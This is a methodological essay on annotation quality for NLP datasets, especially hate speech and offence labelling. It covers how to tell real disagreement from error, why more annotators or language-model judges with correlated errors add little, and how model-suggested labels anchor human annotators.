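Röttger and colleagues divide annotation into two kinds. Prescriptive annotation discourages annotators from using their own judgement and has them apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Descriptive annotation encourages them to give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. A company that wants a model to apply its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either kind better in general, but they argue that most dataset creators have aimed for neither,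 so their datasets don't encode one belief consistently or capture an interpretable range of views.

Prescriptive annotation is suited to applying a written definition, and descriptive annotation to recording the opinions of a population or an affected group. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) classes perspectivist annotation as descriptive. Factual questions fit this division less well, because guidelines can specify where annotators should look but can't make an answer true.

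To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question about criteria but received only a short definition of hate speech.

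| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines led 20 people to apply nearly the same rule, though this doesn't show that the rule defines hate speech well. The control group's result is more worrying for ordinary projects, because its members agreed about as little as the people who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. A team that supplies a one-paragraph definition may think it is measuring whether annotators apply a rule correctly when it is mostly collecting their opinions.

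The meaning of a dissenting label also depends on the kind of annotation. In a prescriptive project, either the annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the team can address either problem. In a descriptive project, the label may reflect a sincere belief or a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, and the team can't tell which from agreement scores.

### Separating variation from error in the VariErr data

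Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model for this problem. They start from the usual assumption that each item has one true label, and split the departures from it into three parts:

label = item's true label + item's difficulty + annotator's stable tendency + momentary noise

They then let the truth vary from person to person:

annotator's own truth = shared interpretation of the item + annotator's stable difference in interpretation

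Under the second equation, an annotator makes an error only when she fails to express her own view. In one of their illustrations, two people label "You're being ridiculous" on two occasions. One calls it offensive both times and the other calls it inoffensive both times, so neither makes an error. In another, both people think sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it, which is an error by that person's own standard. Chew and colleagues advise treating a stable difference between annotators as "unwanted annotator bias" to correct if one assumes a single truth, but say it may be meaningful if one assumes individual truths.

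They tested the model on VariErr, a dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024). Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, the same four people judged blind whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense.

Chew and colleagues had two reference values for the same 1,907 annotations: a consensus label, which was the label whose explanations had received the most approval, and the annotator's own later verdict. The baseline odds in their models imply that a typical label had roughly an 18% chance of being an error by the consensus and a 7% chance by the annotator's later verdict.

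On ambiguous items, where annotators had accepted more than one label, the odds that a label counted as an error against the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items. This is partly because having several accepted labels gives annotators more ways to differ from a single consensus label. But annotators' odds of rejecting their own labels were about a third lower on these items, so they tended to stand by the labels that others disputed.

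Chew and colleagues also modelled who accepted whose labels. They reasoned that if there is one truth, acceptance should vary mostly from item to item, because some items are hard for everybody. Acceptance should vary much more with the writer of the label and the pairing of writer and judge if the truth differs from person to person. The estimated variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.02 for writers and 0.23 for pairs.

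Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but these numbers support that only weakly. Writers and pairs varied less than items, the reverse of the pattern they had set out for individual truths. The large variance among judges may mean only that some people are stricter, which could also explain why some rejected more of their own explanations. The variance among pairs is better evidence of shared interpretations, but they acknowledge that it could come from shared shortcuts or training, and there were only four annotators. They also did not observe momentary noise directly, because their two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same label.

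The review procedure is useful whichever model is right. If an annotator withdraws a label two months later, it was probably a mistake, and if she reaffirms it, it was probably not a slip. But the procedure can't catch stable misunderstandings or prejudices. For example, the four annotators who took "nasty" as an insult would most likely do so again.

### Whether every view of hate speech is valid

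*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) applies the idea of individual truths to hate speech. It treats each annotation as "a valid expression of an individual's perspective" rather than an error against an objective standard. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) had already objected that this approach gives equal validity to every position on what is racist or sexist.

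Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that hate and offence are different concepts. Offence is a personal reaction, so each reader is the authority on it. Racism and sexism consist of prejudices and stereotypes that people form collectively, and researchers can catalogue the stereotypes of a given culture. Whether a statement is hateful therefore depends on whether it contains such a stereotype, and the cultural and historical context supplies a ground truth. For example, "Women need to be protected" may offend few readers and still be sexist. Someone who agrees with a homophobic statement may also mislabel it because they don't want to call it homophobic. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend separate labels for hate and offence, and annotators with relevant experience.

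Annotators may disagree in HateXplain because they apply different thresholds, but another possible explanation is that hate and offence are separate concepts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that 42.6% of all disagreement in the dataset is between the labels "hateful" and "offensive". If the concepts are separate, a post can be both hateful and offensive, and annotators who must choose one label may choose different correct answers. A project could test this by asking about hate and offence separately and checking whether disagreement about hate declines.

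Perspectivists reply that they never meant to deny that labels can be right or wrong. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), strong perspectivism, which keeps the individual labels when training and testing models, accepts that factual tasks have a ground truth but holds that in evaluative tasks the spread of labels is the object of interest. Basile and colleagues likewise expect some divergent labels to come from error, inattention or negligence. This doesn't answer Cercas Curry and colleagues, who deny that identifying hate speech is a matter of individual evaluation.

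A culture rarely supplies one definition of a label. *Web(er) of Hate* argues that every working definition of hate speech is an ideal type, a simplified construct that can't capture all of it. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the example "I hate boomers". Everyone understands the sentence, but people disagree about whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target, and an appeal to cultural context doesn't settle this. Khurana and colleagues still hold that an overt call to exclude a group from society has only one valid label.

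The objection defeats the claim that all annotations are equally good answers to "Is this hate speech?", but it doesn't settle which definition a project should use. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that the norms are unclear in borderline cases and that comprehensive rules may be impossible to implement. Once a project has written down a definition, though, an annotator who correctly reports that a sentence didn't offend her can still be wrong that it contains no stereotype. The two camps are also closer than the dispute suggests. Talat and Abercrombie both co-wrote the objection, but Talat also co-wrote *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, and Abercrombie co-wrote the 2024 survey of perspectivist work.

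### When no true value exists

Sometimes a true value exists but annotators can't determine it. Khurana and colleagues call an item ambiguous if it lacks information needed to judge it. One of their examples is a post containing a reclaimed slur, where the right label depends on who wrote it. The writer's identity is a fact, so under a suitable definition the post has a correct label. Annotators who lean towards the wrong guess on such posts are statistically biased, even if nobody can calculate by how much.

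Other items are open to several valid judgements, and Khurana and colleagues call these polyphonic. If a project asks whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech but doesn't define the term, learning more about the writer won't settle the question. Statistical bias is therefore undefined on such items, not zero. If a dashboard shows an annotator's bias on them as 0.4, that figure must be measured against some other reference, probably the group mean. A reviewer can still find that an annotator is inconsistent.

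When an item has no single correct label, annotators don't always have a settled view of their own that a label could misreport. In another of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, two annotators each call "Oh, that's just perfect" offensive on one occasion and inoffensive on another, and later stand by neither answer.

The problem often lies in the question, which a project can change. "Is this message offensive?" may have no answer, but "What share of our users find it offensive?" and "Does it contain a word on our list?" both have one. Even an open question can have wrong answers. Fleisig and colleagues point out that annotators could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They advise projects to set such limits explicitly before labelling begins, so that people can see and contest them.

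## Check whether the group average is itself wrong

Once a project has chosen a reference value, a reviewer can measure how far each label is from it. Most quality checks measure the distance from the group mean instead. The two distances are related:

label − group mean = (label − reference value) − (group mean − reference value)

An annotator's deviation from the group mean equals the annotator's error minus the mean's error. A check based on deviation works well when the mean has no error, because deviation then equals the annotator's error, but it penalises annotators for the group's mistake when the mean is wrong.

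Suppose ten people rate a message's offensiveness from 0 to 4, and the reference value is 1. Nine answer 3 and one answers 1, so the mean is 2.8.

| | Label | Error | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 3 | +2 | +0.2 |
| The dissenter | 1 | 0 | −1.8 |
| The group mean | 2.8 | +1.8 | 0 |

The dissenter's rating is nine times as far from the mean as anyone else's, and it is the only correct one. If the project removes it as an outlier, the remaining annotators agree perfectly, but the mean rises to 3 and its error grows from 1.8 to 2. Using the median, which outliers hardly affect, doesn't help either, because it is already 3.

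If the reference value had been 3, the ratings and deviations would have been the same, but the nine would have been right and the dissenter wrong by two points. No calculation that uses only the ratings can distinguish these two situations. To find an error in the mean, a reviewer needs outside information, such as reference labels, facts about the annotators, or a second round of labelling under different conditions.

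### Why more annotators from the same pool may not help

An annotator's error usually has one part that is peculiar to that annotator, such as a slip, and another that other annotators share. Averaging shrinks the individual part, because slips upwards tend to cancel slips downwards, but it doesn't shrink the shared part. If the project recruits 90 more people from the same pool, and 81 answer 3 and nine answer 1, the mean is still 2.8.

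*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) makes the same distinction with film ratings. A teenager may be consistently lenient and a protective parent consistently strict. A project can recalibrate each person's ratings, or average them if the leanings differ. But Pradhan and colleagues warn that when workers share a leaning, aggregation can amplify it.

The shared part often changes from item to item. A group might rate sarcasm too harshly and coded insults too leniently. Suppose that each annotator's errors have variance s² across items, and that the errors of any two annotators have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's errors give no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. For n annotators,

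variance of the mean's error = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

To derive this, add up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by n². The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the project adds annotators, but the term r doesn't. With s² set to 1, the variance is:

| Annotators | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
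| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Going from five annotators to 100 cuts the variance of their average rating by 95% if their errors are independent, but by less than a third if the correlation between their errors is 0.3. If everyone rates every item two points too high, this constant bias adds 4 to the mean squared error of the average, however many annotators there are.

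A confidence interval that a team computes from the spread of ratings on one item can hide the error that annotators share, because it reflects only the (1 − r)/n term. As the team adds annotators, the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 100 annotators and r at 0.3, the (1 − r)/n term is 0.007, while the actual variance is 0.307.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine language models from seven developers, all since superseded. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences in the same way as the VariErr annotators. The reference value was the majority label from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

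effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

This is the variance formula rearranged, and by this measure the nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more such models could not raise the effective number above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93, so using models from different developers did not make their errors independent.

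Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on tasks of this kind. That estimate comes from drawing ten labels at a time from the same 100 people whose majority served as the reference value, so a mistake that most of the 100 made could never count as an error. The human figures therefore leave out the errors that matter most when checking whether the group average is wrong.

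Aggregation still reduces disagreement that comes from individual variation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of three human coders, using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Using the coders' majority vote instead of their individual labels raised agreement by 0.08, and doing the same for the models raised it by 0.07. But *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation error can lead to incorrect conclusions even when agreement is high.

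### When voting makes the label worse

For yes-or-no labels, the case for majority voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter independently gives the correct answer with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being correct rises toward certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be correct, so a single voter does best.

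| Annotators | Majority correct if p = 0.6 | Majority correct if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In few projects are annotators wrong more often than right overall, but they can be mostly wrong about a particular kind of item. Suppose they label ordinary messages correctly 85% of the time and coded insults only 20% of the time, and one message in ten is a coded insult. With one annotator per message, 78.5% of labels are right. With a majority vote of five, 88% are right, and with 25, 90%. Meanwhile, the share of coded insults caught falls from 20% to 6% and then to almost nothing. A manager who looks only at overall accuracy will conclude that adding annotators worked.

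### An unrepresentative pool

If the labels are meant to show what a population thinks, their average can be wrong because the annotators differ from that population. Fleisig and colleagues cite figures from 2016 showing that US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, were younger and more often white than the US population. They add that platforms often don't limit how many items one person can label, so a dataset may mostly record the opinions of its busiest annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) analyses a hate speech dataset in which 18 people gave all 86,529 labels.

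Researchers can check the group average by comparing the annotator pool with the population on traits that might affect the labels, looking at each group's share of the labels as well as its share of the people. If the pool and population differ, a standard correction from survey research is post-stratification, which weights each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

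Suppose half of a platform's users speak a certain dialect, but only two of its ten annotators do. The two speakers rate a message 1 and the other eight rate it 3, for a mean of 2.6. Weighting each group by its share of users divided by its share of annotators gives each speaker a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and everyone else 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which lowers the mean to 2.0. A careless rating by a speaker now also shifts the mean four times as much as the same mistake by another annotator.

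In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to training data by duplicating labels from the under-represented group. They tested it on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, half of whom were quicker to see offence. When the pool contained too few of the quicker annotators, the classifiers' predicted probabilities moved away from the share of people who found a tweet offensive, and duplicating labels largely corrected this. The classifiers' F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, hardly changed either way, so a team that monitored only F1 would not have noticed that the pool was unrepresentative.

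Duplication did not clearly improve results for hate speech, which was rarer in the data, except on tweets that annotators disagreed about. The simulation also favored the method, because Eckman and colleagues knew each annotator's type and had made type the only systematic source of difference. In a real project, researchers weight by traits like age or race and have to assume that the two dialect speakers they found resemble other speakers of the dialect.

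Adding annotators from a missing group may not fix a model trained on the data. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that content moderation models remained far from one regional group's judgements regardless of how many of its members had contributed labels. Models from different organisations showed nearly identical gaps, which suggests that the problem arose before training on the task. Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can also be wrong about a question of fact.

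### Missing context

Annotators often see a text without knowing who wrote it, who it was for or what conversation it came from. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which more than half wanted more context on confusing tasks, and over two-thirds thought knowing the purpose of the labelling would help. If all the annotators lack the same information, they may all make the same wrong guess.

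Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They began with two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One had about 25,000 tweets marked as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other had about 100,000 marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. An automated tool estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. That likelihood correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

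Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives, the tweets it flagged that had a different label in that collection.

| False positives | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second classifier, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Both figures can hold only if the collection labels at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test as offensive, which left few tweets that could become false positives. These rates also treat the crowd's labels as correct, so when the crowd wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier did the same, the classifier was counted as right. The table therefore shows that the classifiers treated the dialects differently,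 even when judged against the crowd's labels, but not whether those labels were right.

Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on other tweets. The classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as tweets in White-aligned English. In a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their race, the classifiers flagged those by African American authors as offensive 1.5 times as often. Reading these gaps as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Sap and colleagues state this assumption and say that testing it would take a deep understanding of the norms around profanity.

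Their experiment tested the labels more directly. They took 1,351 tweets, balanced by dialect, label and source, and collected five annotations per tweet from each of three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its estimated dialect, and the remaining 81 saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Everyone said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The results for tweets in African American English were:

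| Group | Mean, "offensive to anyone" | Share answering "yes" | Mean, "offensive to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.55 | 42.5% | 0.33 |
| Dialect shown | 0.44 | 33.1% | no significant change |
| Race shown | 0.44 | 30.1% | 0.25 |

A larger control group would only have made the estimate of 0.55 more precise. The mean depended on something that nobody in that group had been told, and a member who recognised the dialect and answered "no" would have looked like an outlier.

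The experiment doesn't establish that 0.44 is the right answer. About 75% of the workers were White, so the result is weak evidence of how speakers of the dialect would rate the tweets. Sap and colleagues also acknowledge that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may answer differently once race comes up. The instructions in their appendix add to this concern, because workers in both informed groups read that certain words are harmless in African American English, which comes close to giving them the answer. The version that mentioned race also included a warning that workers whose responses were "very different from what we're looking for" might face a quota on future tasks. Some of the fall may therefore come from workers giving the answers they thought were wanted.

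But speakers of the dialect would already know that these words can be harmless, so it is fair to give other annotators that context. A stricter experiment would tell one group only which dialect the text is in, tell another group the dialect and that these words can be harmless, and ask speakers of the dialect for reference ratings.

A project can run the same kind of check on a few hundred items by randomly assigning annotators to see them with or without the extra context, then comparing the two groups' mean labels. If the means differ, the annotators without context were answering a vaguer question than the project intended.

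Annotators may also be missing context about the task. Pradhan and colleagues give the example "Is there a dog in this image?" Annotators could all say no to a toy dog, which suits a team building a self-driving car but not one building a search engine for a shop. In their workflow, crowdworkers search for examples that the instructions leave unclear, the project's owner labels some of them, and these labelled examples go into the instructions. This improved accuracy across image-labelling tasks.

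### Dependence, and labels that a model suggests first

When annotators see one another's answers, their own are no longer independent. The same happens when a project shows every annotator the same label from a language model and asks for corrections, as many projects now do. In their review of annotation research, Munir and colleagues conclude that this causes "deep-seated anchoring bias", a pull towards the first answer one sees.

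Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much AI suggestions shift people's labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main task, annotators tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination with any of 20 themes, with five people tagging each excerpt. Some saw only the text. Others also saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as a list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as highlighted answers in the form.

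Without suggestions, 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed were applied by a majority of the annotators. With suggestions, 81% to 87% were. The share applied by all five annotators rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and the highlighted answers had the strongest effect. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work faster, and they failed simple comprehension questions about as often.

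The suggestions also changed how often some labels appeared. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unassisted labels, with 4 instances. It had 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's list. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when graded against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same. GPT-4's tags might have been better than the crowd's, but Schroeder and colleagues had no independent reference value to check this. The rise in agreement isn't evidence that GPT-4's tags were better, because suggestions would have raised agreement whether they were good or bad.

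Suggestions don't always have so strong an effect. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark events in ambiguous surveillance videos and label them normal or abnormal, half the time with a model's suggestions. The suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with one another, but hardly changed the variety of the labels. People seem to have used the suggestions mainly to decide where an event started and stopped. This was a small pilot, and Gutiérrez and colleagues don't rule out a subtler influence on the labels.

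What the annotation tool displays also affects the labels. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a model drew boxes around objects, and annotators who were shown which boxes were uncertain edited the low-uncertainty ones less often than other annotators did. That saves effort if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, but it makes annotators less likely to correct the model's confident mistakes.

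To check whether suggestions influence the labels, a project can withhold them on a random share of items and compare the results. Gutiérrez and colleagues also recommend recording how many suggestions people accept unchanged. A simple safeguard, used in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), is to show annotators the model's output only after they have made their own first judgement. The model still found some examples that people had overlooked.

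Sending a doubtful label to more reviewers can fail for the same reason. If reviewers approve correct labels 80% of the time and incorrect ones 20% of the time, each approval multiplies the odds that the label is correct by four, and five independent approvals raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. But if a shared bias would make reviewers approve this particular label 80% of the time even when it is wrong, five approvals leave the odds unchanged.

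In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove that a system which assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label in this way. Their own system considers both explanations, a correct label or a shared bias, and chooses between another review, a fresh label and a final arbiter. Where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by a modest average of 4.65% compared with a system that tracked the two explanations separately. Projects can also apply the theory without software. After a couple of approvals, they may learn more by asking somebody new to label the item without seeing the existing label than by asking for a third approval.

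### Shared ignorance

Whether people catch a bad suggestion depends partly on what they know. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people tables from company reports and a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them, and they used expert labels as the reference values. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the task's rules, even though the rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen.

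By Condorcet's arithmetic, if five people each have a 31% chance of catching an error, a majority of them will catch it about 18% of the time. A bonus for the most accurate annotators made no meaningful difference, as one would expect if the participants lacked understanding rather than effort. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

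Annotators can also be ignorant of a culture. Munir and colleagues mention a study of tweets from Chicago in which students consistently saw less aggression than community members did.

One check is to mix in items with known answers, covering each kind of knowledge the task might need, and to report the majority's accuracy for each kind separately. An overall score would hide the gap between the 31% and the 82%. Another is to have someone with the relevant knowledge review a random sample of the items that everyone agreed on. Projects usually review only disputed items, so they miss errors that every annotator makes. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 29 of the 319 pairs they all agreed on.

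### Rules that discard minority ratings

A project can collect good labels from a suitable pool of annotators and still combine them into a wrong result. If 40% of annotators find each of 50 jokes offensive, a majority vote labels all 50 inoffensive. Outlier filters can have a similar effect on ratings by discarding those far from the average.

Prabhakaran and colleagues examined whose views the majority label reflects. They used kappa to measure each annotator's agreement with that label on eight yes-or-no tasks. On the disgust recognition task, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3, as did roughly a third of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative. This second group had reported its demographics. White annotators in it averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. There were no significant differences between men and women, or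 among conservatives, moderates and liberals.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27). The significance test also seems to use about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, so it may count some people more than once and overstate the evidence. And since each annotator's own label counts toward the majority, members of a large group will match it more often even if nobody is mistaken. The result shows that aggregated labels represented White annotators slightly better on this task, but not which group's labels were more accurate.

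Later studies, reviewed by Fleisig and colleagues, have mixed results on who disagrees. One found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict disagreement about hate speech well, and another found no significant gender differences across several tasks. A third found that race mattered for hate speech but gender and education did not, while annotators' use of social media and their views on whether online toxicity is a problem were very helpful predictors. These results are compatible with the many group differences that Giorgi and colleagues found, because in a large dataset a difference can be statistically significant without helping much to predict any one person's labels.

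A project can check a rule by computing its labels with and without the rule and seeing which items change and whose ratings disappear. Comparing ratings by race or gender is worthwhile where annotators have agreed to share that information, but it can miss a minority that the usual categories don't capture. Prabhakaran and colleagues' first calculation, which measures each annotator's agreement with the final labels, needs no demographic data. If a third of the annotators score below 0.3, the final labels don't describe the group's opinion, and somebody should read the items on which those annotators were outvoted.

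## Check whether the disagreeing annotator knows more

A reviewer can start by reading the items on which an annotator was outvoted, but also needs evidence about the annotator to judge the dissent. A reviewer who doesn't know that a hand sign in a photograph is a gang insult will think the photograph is harmless, as the majority did.

An annotator may disagree without having done anything wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* lists five sources of annotation problems, and two of them are instructions and items that give too little information to settle the label. The paper cites research on managers who treated widespread disagreement of this kind as individual error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the labels for an item vary widely across the whole group, clearer instructions or more context will help more than investigating individual annotators.

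If one annotator or a few keep departing from the rest, there are four likely causes. A careless annotator didn't read the item properly or clicked without thinking. A prejudiced one let an attitude towards a group of people shape the label. Someone with a different threshold noticed what everyone else did, but needs more evidence, or less, before saying yes. A better-informed annotator knows something relevant that the others don't. Each cause tends to leave different evidence:

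| Evidence | Carelessness | Prejudice | Different threshold | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeat labelling** | Labels change | Labels stay the same | Labels change mainly on borderline items | Labels stay the same |
| **Clear-cut control items** | Fails some | Passes, unless they concern the disliked group | Passes | Passes |
| **Direction of disagreement** | Random, or always the same answer | Depends on which group the item concerns | The same on all kinds of item | Depends on a particular cue |
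| **Stated reasons** | Missing or irrelevant | Often a pretext | The same facts as the others give | A fact that the others missed |
| **Agreement with people of the same background** | No higher than with anyone else | High if they share the prejudice | High if they face the same costs | High if they learned the same things |

An annotator can be both knowledgeable and careless, so these tests are better at ruling out a cause of disagreement than at proving that there is only one.

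### Carelessness

The most direct test is to have annotators label some items again after a delay. Hardly anyone does this. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found only 56 papers that reported it in an archive of more than 80,000 on computational linguistics. One person interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

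Abercrombie and colleagues also ran the experiment behind the 25% inconsistency figure that *Beyond Consensus* cites. Sixteen people labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, and again two weeks later. When asked whether a text was offensive, yes or no, they repeated their earlier label 74.4% of the time. If an annotator gives their usual answer to an item with probability q, the chance that two labels match is q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.744 when q is about 0.85, so roughly 15% of the labels differed from the annotator's usual answer. The researchers had chosen items that divided earlier annotators, so labels for ordinary items are probably more consistent. Across all four tasks, the most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%. A reviewer should therefore compare a disagreeing annotator's consistency with that of colleagues rather than with 100%.

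Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat labels would also explain disagreement. In their scheme, annotators who disagree but give the same answers again hold different opinions, while answers that change point to ambiguous items or poor work. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The classes didn't predict the agreement scores, and the two researchers often disagreed about the classes, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

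A project that repeats only its most disputed items will make its annotators look more careless than they are, because extreme scores tend to be followed by more moderate ones whatever caused them. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts, including some on which their first scores had differed widely. They changed those scores the most, and their second scores correlated better with each other (0.678) than with their own first scores.

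*ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging annotators by their self-consistency instead of their distance from the group, which would keep unusual but coherent views. This protects an annotator who disagrees because they know more, but it would also keep one who answers "no" to everything, because those answers are consistent too.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets that identify spammers, meaning annotators who failed the original projects' quality checks. One had 19 spammers among 123 annotators and the other had 40 among 207. Most spammers labelled much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. The paper tested three common filters: average agreement with other annotators, MACE and CrowdTruth, the last two of which estimate each annotator's reliability from the labels. On one dataset, no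 filter classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody would have. On the other, two filters helped slightly if they removed only the lowest-scoring few percent. Stricter settings mostly removed honest dissenters and moved the average label away from that of the honest annotators.

Control items with obvious answers can catch people who always answer the same way, but only if the obvious answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) put five checks in each batch of 40 questions: an instruction to choose a particular answer, two repeated questions, and two tweets chosen as clearly inoffensive or highly offensive. It dropped batches that failed at least two checks, which removed 12% of the data. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used five control items that were all undeniably inoffensive, so someone who marked everything "not offensive at all" would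 have passed.

The controls also shouldn't depend on disputed knowledge. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took its controls from posts on which annotators from every country in the study had agreed, so a control was less likely to test familiarity with one country's slang. An annotator can still fail a control because they alone recognise a coded insult, so somebody should read any control that an otherwise reliable annotator fails.

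### A different threshold

Even two people who read a message in exactly the same way can label it differently if mistakes cost them different amounts. Let p be the probability that a message is a threat. Flagging it is the better choice when

p × (cost of missing a threat) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

which means flagging whenever p is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of missing a threat)

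If a false alarm and a missed threat are equally bad, the threshold for labelling something a threat is a probability of 0.5. If a missed threat is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 0.1. Without either misreading anything, two annotators who both see a 30% chance of a threat will give opposite labels if one uses a threshold of 0.5 and the other uses 0.1.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a person's threshold from their ability to tell cases apart. It measures the ability as

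d′ = z(share of threats flagged) − z(share of harmless messages flagged)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve: 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

| Annotator | Threats flagged | Harmless messages flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 84% | 50% | 1 |
| High threshold | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| Better informed | 84% | 16% | 2 |

The annotator with the low threshold catches as many threats as the better-informed one but raises more false alarms, and only that difference distinguishes them. To count false alarms, a project needs reference labels that don't come from the annotators' own vote, such as labels based on later events or supplied by the people who wrote the messages. Without them, it can at least ask annotators to rank items instead of answering yes or no. If two people rank the items in the same order but set the cutoff in different places,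 they differ in threshold.

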